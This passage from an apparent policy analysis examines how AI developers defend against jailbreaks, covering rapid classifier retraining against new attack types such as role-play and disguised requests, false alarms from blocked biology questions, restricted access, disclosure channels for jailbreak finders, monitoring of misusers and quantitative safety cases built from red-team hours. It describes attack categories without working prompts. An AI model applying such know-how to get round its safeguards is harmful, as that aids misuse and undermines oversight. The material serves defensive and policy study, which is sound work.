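The retrained classifier cut the success rate of the same kinds of attack by a factor of more than 240, and that of altered versions it hadn't seen by a factor of more than 15. Much of the improvement came from the imitations. When the researchers retrained the classifier on the original examples alone, an average of 12% of attacks still succeeded, compared with about 1.3% when they used all the imitations.

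A fifteenfold reduction makes a persistent attacker easier to catch, but doesn't stop them. If an altered attack worked 60% of the time before the fix, it would work 4% of the time afterwards. The attacker would need an average of 25 attempts instead of about two, and each failure would give the developer another chance to notice the attack.

The researchers chose the altered versions in advance, so no attacker was adapting to the new classifier's behaviour. Peng and colleagues warn that attackers who know about the method may find ways around it. They also assume that the developer can recognise a jailbroken answer after sending it, which is the hardest part if the attacker is careful.

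Sangfor's system uses a similar approach on live traffic but starts from at least 30 examples instead of one. Ming and colleagues followed one small classifier through six updates, each aimed at a new threat. The scores below are out of 100 and fall if the classifier misses harmful messages or flags harmless ones.

| Threat, in order of update | Original classifier | Just before its own update | Just after |
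|---|---|---|---|
| Requests in classical Chinese | 72.7 | 72.7 | 96.7 |
| Misinformation about territory | 21.6 | 24.6 | 99.0 |
| Misinformation that could cause physical harm | 61.0 | 70.0 | 99.2 |
| Help with gambling | 52.4 | 60.0 | 98.6 |
| Role-play | 84.1 | 87.3 | 98.4 |
| Requests disguised with mathematical symbols | 58.0 | 68.7 | 97.0 |

Each update worked very well against its own threat, and the classifier kept nearly all of its earlier gains. It also did well on versions of the three jailbreaks that other researchers had published, scoring between 92 and 97 after the last update. But the updates helped much less with threats the classifier hadn't yet been updated for. Five updates for other threats raised the score for mathematical symbols by only about 11 points, and the update for that threat added another 28. Fast patching therefore shortens the time that each new kind of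 attack works, but does little to stop the next kind from working at first.

From April to June 2026, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. It failed twice on an attack in a language with little training data, so staff took over. It also handles only single requests and single exchanges. AISI's jailbreak of GPT-5.5 worked over several turns with the model acting as an agent. Sangfor's results don't show that a developer could patch such an attack in a day.

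Detectors can also miss attacks. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) found that a fixed classifier blocked 72% of plainly harmful prompts but only 12% to 50% of three unfamiliar kinds of jailbreak. It proposed retraining whenever incoming prompts look unlike the training data. When Ming and colleagues tried this method on their six threats, it did fairly well on the jailbreaks, but the two kinds of misinformation never triggered it. They were comparing a rival method with their own, but the result is plausible because the misinformation looked like ordinary text and the method looks for unusual prompts.

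### The cost of false alarms

A developer can block nearly every jailbreak in a subject by blocking nearly every question about it. Anthropic came close to doing this with biology when it launched Fable 5. Its assessments showed that the model could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon, so the company sent almost all biology questions to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* says the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average, but the product was much worse for a medical student than for a programmer, which an average doesn't show.

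Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported at launch that Anthropic expected to block fewer harmless requests over time. On 7 August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced an update that cut these biology fallbacks by about 85% in the company's own tests. Anthropic had spent several weeks rewriting the classifier's rules, consulting experts, producing new training data and checking the result. Users can now get help with things like laboratory results, symptoms and coursework. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still trigger fallbacks, so Anthropic says professional researchers can't yet use Fable 5 for biology or drug development.

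False alarms are hard to avoid because harmful requests are rare. Suppose a model receives a million biology questions a day, ten of them from people planning an attack, and its classifier blocks 900,000 of the harmless ones. If false alarms fell by 85%, the classifier would still block 13,500 harmless questions for each harmful request, or 135,000 a day, which is too many for any team to review by hand.

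The 85% figure doesn't measure how the change affected safety. A developer can reduce false alarms by making the classifier better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones, or by making it less strict, which lets more harmful requests through. Anthropic describes the first approach and says it verified that the new classifier still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research. But it doesn't report the rate of missed requests before or after the change, so outsiders can't check how much of the improvement came from distinguishing requests better.

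Better training can sometimes reduce both kinds of error. Sangfor's original classifier caught 97% of harmful role-play but flagged 67% of harmless role-play. After the update, it caught about as much harmful role-play and flagged only 1.7% of the harmless kind. Anthropic's defence of its cautious launch is reasonable, because the alternative was to hold the whole model back for weeks or months, including from the many people who never ask about biology.

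### Limiting who can search

Developers can also reduce the danger of an undiscovered jailbreak by letting fewer people use the riskiest abilities. Anthropic did this with Mythos 5, and according to tbreak, only a set of US organisations had access to its successor, Mythos 5.1, when it launched in September. Anthropic has also introduced a verification programme that gives life-science professionals models with looser biology safeguards.

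OpenAI first gave a small group of testers access to Astra's advanced cybersecurity abilities, and planned to extend access to defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Astra refuses a broader range of cybersecurity requests from accounts that OpenAI considers higher risk.

Vetted professionals who get a less restricted model have little need to look for jailbreaks, but they may discover abilities that ordinary users can't reach. A staged release first gives a small group the same abilities that later users will get, so the developer has time to fix the problems the group finds. Restricting risky accounts doesn't change how many people search for jailbreaks and unexpected abilities, but it makes the search harder for people the developer distrusts, some of whom will be honest security researchers.

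Limited access also removes harmless people who would have found and reported a jailbreak. Suppose 1,000 equally skilled people are looking for the same jailbreak and ten of them are hostile. If every harmless finder reports it and the developer fixes it immediately, a hostile person will find it first 1% of the time. Now suppose vetting reduces the group to 50, including one hostile person using a stolen account. The search takes 20 times as long, but the chance that a hostile person finds the jailbreak first rises to 2%.

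The benefit of limited access depends on whether vetting removes a larger share of hostile people than of harmless ones. Good vetting should do this easily, and if it keeps out every hostile person, nobody in the group will misuse what they find. But a jailbreak that 50 people fail to find will still work when the developer opens access to everyone. A limited release improves safety more if the developer also pays people to attack the safeguards during it.

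### Where can a finder report a jailbreak?

The calculation assumed that every harmless finder reports the jailbreak. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that many can't. They say only OpenAI and Anthropic offer a concrete way to report jailbreaks, and finders of weapons-related ones must first be admitted to a private bounty. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI (now SpaceXAI) exclude jailbreaks from any vulnerability-reporting programmes they have. Someone outside the bounties can't safely post a working weapons jailbreak on social media, and may have broken the developer's rules just by testing it.

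An earlier survey suggests that the problem extends well beyond the leading developers. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) found that 44% of vendors didn't mention AI in their policies. Another 39% either dismissed reports about AI or had no way to receive any.

Google says jailbreaks need "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", so a disclosure programme isn't the right solution and users should rely on the feedback buttons in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried these buttons, but received no acknowledgement and found nowhere to describe a jailbreak method rather than a single bad answer. They also dispute that fixes have to take so long, arguing that a developer can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Results from Peng's team and Sangfor support this for many attacks, but not all. Even when a fix does take a long time, Google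 would be better off knowing about the jailbreak.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave's other main complaint is that the confidentiality agreements for the biology bounties don't clearly let participants warn a second company whose model has the same weakness. Some secrecy is necessary, because publishing a working jailbreak before the fix would help attackers. They would keep the prompts and harmful answers secret, but let participants describe their work in general terms after a fix and warn governments and other affected developers.

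Anthropic's newer channel for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 already works much like this. Anyone can submit a report without signing a confidentiality agreement. They can also tell other companies about the jailbreak, and they can publish it once they have agreed on the timing with Anthropic. Anthropic doesn't pay for reports made through this channel, which doesn't cover biological or chemical weapons.

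OpenAI's public Safety Bug Bounty is narrower and excludes jailbreaks that only produce rude language or information that a search engine would easily find. OpenAI may reward other flaws case by case if they lead directly to harm and have a clear remedy. Ordinary software flaws can earn much more than jailbreaks. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* that the new maximum applies to exceptional critical findings. It is more than three times the $50,000 that OpenAI offers for a universal biological jailbreak.

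In the longer term, Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse that would grade reports, warn every affected developer at once and publish how long fixes take. They model it on the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which has coordinated reports of software flaws since 1988. *FLARE-AI* (2026) describes a first version of the reporting part, which a group of researchers has built. After examining 12 existing systems, the paper concludes that finders often don't know where to report and that organisations rarely share the reports they receive. According to Carnegie Mellon University, the new tool can send reports to the CERT center, whose experts can then arrange disclosure with the affected companies. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* acknowledges that the demonstration version delivers reports to only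 a few organisations that have agreed to receive them.

### When a fix comes too late or never arrives

Hadley (2026) explains in *Guardrails Under Test* that the developer of an open-weight model loses almost all of these remedies. It may never get the first example that a rapid response needs, because it can't see how people use the model. The University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* reports that researchers tested 21 leading open-weight models and could modify every one to get past its safeguards.

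Tech Policy Press points out that governments still have some power over these models. Most people download them from a platform such as Hugging Face or run them on a large company's cloud, and a US ban could cover both. A ban would probably stop many companies and casual users, but it wouldn't stop an attacker who already has a copy and a suitable computer, or who uses a service in another country.

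Privacy limits what developers can see even when they host the model. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* says Anthropic requires 30-day retention of all traffic to the two models. If an attacker spreads a project evenly over six months, 30 days of records contain only about a sixth of it. Keeping records longer would help investigators, but it would also expose more private customer conversations to theft or, as Forrester's analysis suggests, to government access.

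Malicious users don't report the jailbreaks they find. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking, for example to design explosive devices. Developers have to catch such people through monitoring, which works much better against projects that take many conversations. If a monitor has an independent 10% chance of detecting each harmful conversation, it has a 99.5% chance of catching someone who needs 50 of them, but only a 10% chance of catching someone who needs one.

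Peng and colleagues accept that rapid response may not be enough when a single answer can directly cause great harm. If the first person to use a jailbreak gets that answer, fixing the jailbreak stops only later users. Rapid response works better against a weapons project that needs months of help, although the attacker keeps every answer they have saved.

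## How can testing effort be turned into an estimate of risk after release?

Before the launch of Claude Fable 5, bounty hunters spent more than 1,000 hours attacking its safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. By the rule of three, people like them could still find one as often as every 333 hours or so. At that rate, if 1,000 equally skilled misusers each tried for 40 hours, about 113 would succeed. If they were a tenth as productive, about 12 would. To decide whether to release a model, a developer also needs to know how many people would try, how long they would keep trying and how much harm the model could help them do.

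*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how a developer could combine these things in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes two kinds of safety case for misuse. A developer can argue that its model isn't capable enough to cause serious harm, or that its safeguards keep people from using its dangerous abilities. Clymer and colleagues work through the second argument for an imaginary developer.

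### From hours of testing to expected harm

Experts first write a set of harmful requests that represent the steps of a dangerous project. Red-teamers then try to get the model to answer them, in any order. Each answer gets a score from 0 to 1, where 1 means it is as helpful as an answer from the model without safeguards. Each red-teamer's results form a curve that shows how many requests they had gotten the model to fulfill after a given number of hours. This is more informative than a statement that nobody found a universal jailbreak, because it includes partial successes.

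The developer measures the effect of account bans separately, because testers who keep losing their accounts spend less time looking for jailbreaks. The system notifies testers when it would have banned them and adds a penalty to their time. To set the penalty, another team measures how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks. Experts estimate the effect of illegal methods that the team can't try.

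The developer then estimates the yearly risk with an uplift model:

risk = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the expected number of attempts per year and D is the expected damage from a successful one. The function f(t) describes how much time attackers are willing to invest, and p(t) is the chance of success for someone who invests time t. The developer calculates the risk with the safeguarded model and without any model, and the difference is the risk that the model adds. (The paper's printed formula for the case without a model uses the p(t) of an unguarded model, apparently by mistake.)

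Safeguards lower the risk by making attackers take longer. Suppose someone with an unguarded model makes three requests a day and has a 10% chance of success after 120 requests, or 40 days. If getting past the safeguards adds 50 days, they reach the same chance after 90 days. If half of all attackers would work for 40 days but only a tenth would work for 90, the safeguards cut the number who reach a 10% chance of success by four-fifths.

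The developer releases the model only if the added risk is below its chosen threshold, such as a number of expected deaths per year. After release, the red team keeps searching, sometimes for months. It can use jailbreaks found on the internet or bought on black markets, as a real attacker might. If the new results suggest the risk will exceed the threshold, the developer has a month to improve the safeguards or restrict access.

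Clymer and colleagues chose one month arbitrarily, but they show how to check whether it is short enough. They simulated a universal jailbreak that suddenly makes the safeguards useless. With their example numbers, the risk took three months to pass the threshold because attackers needed a long time to turn the model's answers into an attack. A month would be far too long for a harm that takes only a few days or a few answers, a problem they leave open.

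### How many misusers get through?

In this invented example, 1,000 people a year want a model's help with something harmful. They are willing to try for 20 hours on average, and the share willing to try for at least t hours is e^(−t/20). Anyone who tries for long enough gets the help. If the developer bans accounts, attackers lose an account for every 10 hours of trying and need five hours to replace it, so a bypass that would otherwise take 10 hours takes 15. Once someone publishes the bypass, using it takes one hour.

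| Situation | Get through without bans | Get through with bans |
|---|---|---|
| Each person needs 10 hours to find a bypass | 607 | 472 |
| Each person needs 100 hours to find a bypass | 7 | 0.6 |
| Someone has published the technique | 951 | 928 |

Suppose that bypassing the safeguards raises a person's chance of a successful attack by one percentage point, and that the developer accepts at most 0.1 extra successful attacks a year. With bans, the 100-hour bypass leads to about 0.006 extra successful attacks a year, so the developer can release the model. The 10-hour bypass leads to 4.7, which is too many to release it.

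Publishing a bypass has the largest effect in the table. With bans in place, it raises the number of people who get through the stronger safeguards from 0.6 to 928, and the difference between the 10-hour and 100-hour bypasses disappears. The model then adds successful attacks at a rate of 9.3 a year, which would use up the year's allowance in about four days. This is much faster than in the simulation by Clymer and colleagues, because the example assumes that people get all the help they need as soon as they get through.

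If a bypass takes 100 hours to find, that is a serious obstacle for one misuser but not for a large group of hobbyists. If users spend 1,200 hours a week looking for faults, as in the earlier example, and are as productive as these misusers, they will find the bypass about 12 times a week. If one finder in 20 publishes it, there is a 45% chance that it becomes public in the first week and a 91% chance within four weeks. A developer that left publication out of its estimate would release this model believing the risk was well below its threshold, and the risk would probably exceed that threshold within about a month.

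If nobody publishes a bypass, the number of misusers who succeed depends on how long a bypass takes compared with how long they keep trying. If they would try for 40 hours on average instead of 20, the number who get through the 100-hour safeguards without bans rises from 7 to 82. Halving the time a bypass takes would have the same effect. Red teaming can measure that time, but the developer has to guess how long misusers would keep trying, and Clymer and colleagues rely on expert judgement for this.

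The estimate depends most on the most patient attackers. If ten of the 1,000 would never give up, at least ten get through however long the bypass takes. The estimated number who get through with the 100-hour bypass and bans then rises from 0.6 to 10.5, and the developer can no longer release the model. Another thousand hours of red teaming wouldn't show whether such attackers exist.

### Are testers at least as good as attackers?

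The safety case assumes that red-teamers are, on average, more skilled than the attackers and have similar resources. This is reasonable for the attackers Clymer and colleagues consider, who are individuals with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. It would be a poor assumption for a group like the one that used Claude for espionage in 2025.

Testers also need a reason to do their best. Clymer and colleagues recommend paying contractors a bonus for defeating the safeguards, replacing those who do much worse than the others, and making sure no contractor owns shares in the developer, since a tester with shares might lose money by finding a jailbreak that delays the launch.

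Clymer and colleagues use the testers' own times as a cautious estimate for attackers. If testers are faster than attackers, a developer could instead multiply the testers' times by a conversion factor. FAR.AI's expert-guided attacks were 12 to 26 times as likely to succeed as random ones. With that conversion, a bypass that took a tester 10 hours would take a novice 120 to 260, and the number who get through without bans would fall from 607 to three at most. But FAR.AI compared an expert with a program that combined known techniques at random, and nobody knows whether real novices would do better or worse than the program. Using the testers' times unchanged seems wiser when the conversion could turn a clear failure into a pass.

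An estimate of risk after release also has to distinguish between how hard a jailbreaking technique is to find and how hard it is to use, as Anthropic's draft severity scale does. Red-team hours mostly measure how hard it is to find. To measure how hard it is to use, a developer should also give the finished technique to someone with no jailbreaking experience and record how long they take to get a useful answer.

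### Do hours add up, and do techniques stay put?

1,000 hours of testing could mean 100 people who tried for 10 hours each or ten people who tried for 100. If a jailbreak takes one person at least 40 hours of continuous work, the 100 people will never find it, although the ten might. Participants in Anthropic's first classifier bounty averaged about 26 hours each, so their total is little evidence of what an attacker could find in 200 hours. Clymer and colleagues use a separate curve for each tester, which avoids this problem if some testers continue for as long as a determined attacker would.

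The basic uplift model treats each attempt as independent, so it leaves out the sharing of jailbreaks. The simulation of a sudden universal jailbreak and the continued red teaming partly make up for this, but the simulation assumes that a new jailbreak doesn't change the number of people who try. A well-publicised jailbreak might attract people who would not have looked for one, and the risk would then rise faster than the simulation predicts.

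Techniques that work on older models can also work on newer ones, as with the 11 known jailbreaks that Hall reported for Fable 5. Anyone who already had one of them needed almost no time to find a bypass. A developer should therefore run every jailbreak it can collect or buy before counting its testers' hours.

### Is the released system the one they tested?

Developers often change their safeguards after people have tested them. In Anthropic's first bounty, for example, testers spent all their hours on a prototype of its classifiers. Anthropic reported that the updated version was about as robust, but it based this on synthetic tests.

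Clymer and colleagues allow the test to differ from real use only if the differences make it easier for the red team than for a real attacker, or if the developer measures their effect separately. Their hypothetical developer updates its safeguards every 24 hours to block newly discovered jailbreaks. A tester with a universal jailbreak could get every request answered before the next update, whereas a real attacker could use only a few answers a day. The developer therefore also updates the safeguards during the test whenever a tester has had three requests answered.

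### What the EU asks for

The EU's AI Act places duties on companies that develop general-purpose models, and the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) explains how they can comply. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the code is voluntary. The Commission says the code's safety chapter is relevant only to the few companies with the most advanced models.

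Companies that sign the code must test their safeguards under attack, and test them more thoroughly if the decision to release depends heavily on them. They must also consider how likely the safeguards are to become less effective. Their testers need enough time, and need to be at least as good at bringing out a model's abilities as the relevant misusers would be. Under the code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most risks and methods, or about 1,600 hours of work for ten full-time testers.

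Before release, the company must send the EU's AI Office a report describing the access and resources its testers had. The public gets at most a summary of it, but regulators should learn roughly how much effort went into the tests. They may still struggle to compare companies, because the code doesn't require a standard measure, such as the hours or money needed to find a jailbreak.

A company has to list foreseeable conditions under which its argument for release would no longer hold, and update its report if one of them occurs. For example, it could list the publication of a universal jailbreak. It must also update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months, unless the model's abilities, tendencies and tools haven't changed. That exemption doesn't suit jailbreaks very well, because safeguards can become weaker as attackers learn, even if the model stays the same.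 The company would still have to update the report if it had good reason to think that weaker safeguards had undermined its argument.

Companies must also monitor their models after release. The code suggests methods such as bug bounties and watching public forums. With some exceptions for models no riskier than earlier ones, companies must give independent evaluators free access to the released model and to a version with the fewest safeguards. They normally can't delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days.

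METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) turns the code into sample commitments for an imaginary developer. For instance, the developer runs lighter tests when it gives a model new tools, and generally repeats the full assessment of its most capable models every six months.

### What developers ask of themselves

Unlike the safety case, developers' own frameworks mostly use capability thresholds. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), companies usually decide when to add cybersecurity safeguards based on what a model can do. A risk threshold would be more direct, but companies find it hard to apply reliably because future risks are so uncertain. Developers can use a capability threshold to decide when a model needs strong safeguards, but not how many hours of attack those safeguards should withstand.

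GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level of capability. Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite added public goals, including automated red teaming that goes beyond the earlier bug bounties, according to AI Productivity's *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap*. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, provides for regular risk reports and external review. In its first risk report, Anthropic said it expected to publish one every three to six months and to cover safeguards as well as models.

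In May, OpenAI (2026) published a governance framework that relates its practices to the EU code and California's law on advanced AI. The main policy is still OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). The Decoder reported that under this policy OpenAI would publish reports on how well its safeguards work and use those reports in release decisions. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticised the policy for not making clear how much assurance would be enough. The criticism mainly concerned models that might work against their developers, but jailbreak testing raises the same question. OpenAI was preparing another version in August, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

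Developers can reconsider old results each time they publish a regular report. But a reporting schedule alone doesn't make them disclose how many hours their testers spent, or withdraw a result when attackers have learned something new.

### Checking predictions against what happens

Estimates of catastrophic risk are hard to check because catastrophes are so rare. But a developer could publish the probability that someone will find a serious jailbreak within 7, 30 and 90 days of release, and it may learn within weeks whether its prediction was right.

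A developer can make a first forecast from red-teaming that found no jailbreaks. Suppose testers searched for 1,000 hours, and the developer had considered every possible rate of discovery equally likely before they started. The chance that equally skilled people will find a jailbreak in the next m hours is then m/(1,000 + m). If users with the same skill search for a total of 1,200 hours a week, the chance is 55% in the first week and 83% within four weeks. If users are only a tenth as effective per hour as testers, the chances fall to 11% and 32%. These forecasts differ enough that the results of several launches would show which assumption about users was closer to the truth.

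One common way to score a forecast is to subtract the probability from the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and square the result. Lower scores are better. If one developer predicts a 10% chance of a serious jailbreak within 30 days and another predicts 60%, and someone finds one on day 12, the first scores 0.81 and the second 0.16. A single launch is weak evidence of a developer's accuracy, because events with a 10% chance do happen. But if a developer predicts 10% for each of 20 launches and people find serious jailbreaks in eight of them, it has been far too confident.

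The developer has to define a serious jailbreak in advance, and someone else should judge whether a claim qualifies. Otherwise there will be disputes like the one over Pliny's jailbreak of Fable 5. A 30-day forecast shouldn't count as correct if the developer withdrew the model after three days. Nobody knows how many hours users spend searching for jailbreaks, so it would help to make a separate forecast for a bounty that records participants' hours.

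Some existing predictions come close to this. OpenAI finalised its forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4 before it looked at the real rates, although these forecasts concerned ordinary use. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would break its Zero Energy network, but two did. Anthropic predicted that someone would probably find a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 eventually, but it gave no date, so nobody can prove the prediction wrong.

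The EU code already gives companies a reason to track how accurate their predictions are. It requires them to estimate when their models will reach the next level of risk, and they can express these estimates as probabilities. They must also include a safety margin that accounts for how accurate similar assessments have been in the past. If jailbreaks had typically taken a tenth of the predicted effort, a developer could divide its next estimate by ten. In the invented example, it would then treat a 100-hour bypass as a 10-hour one and expect 472 people to get through instead of 0.6, so it would have to improve the safeguards before release.
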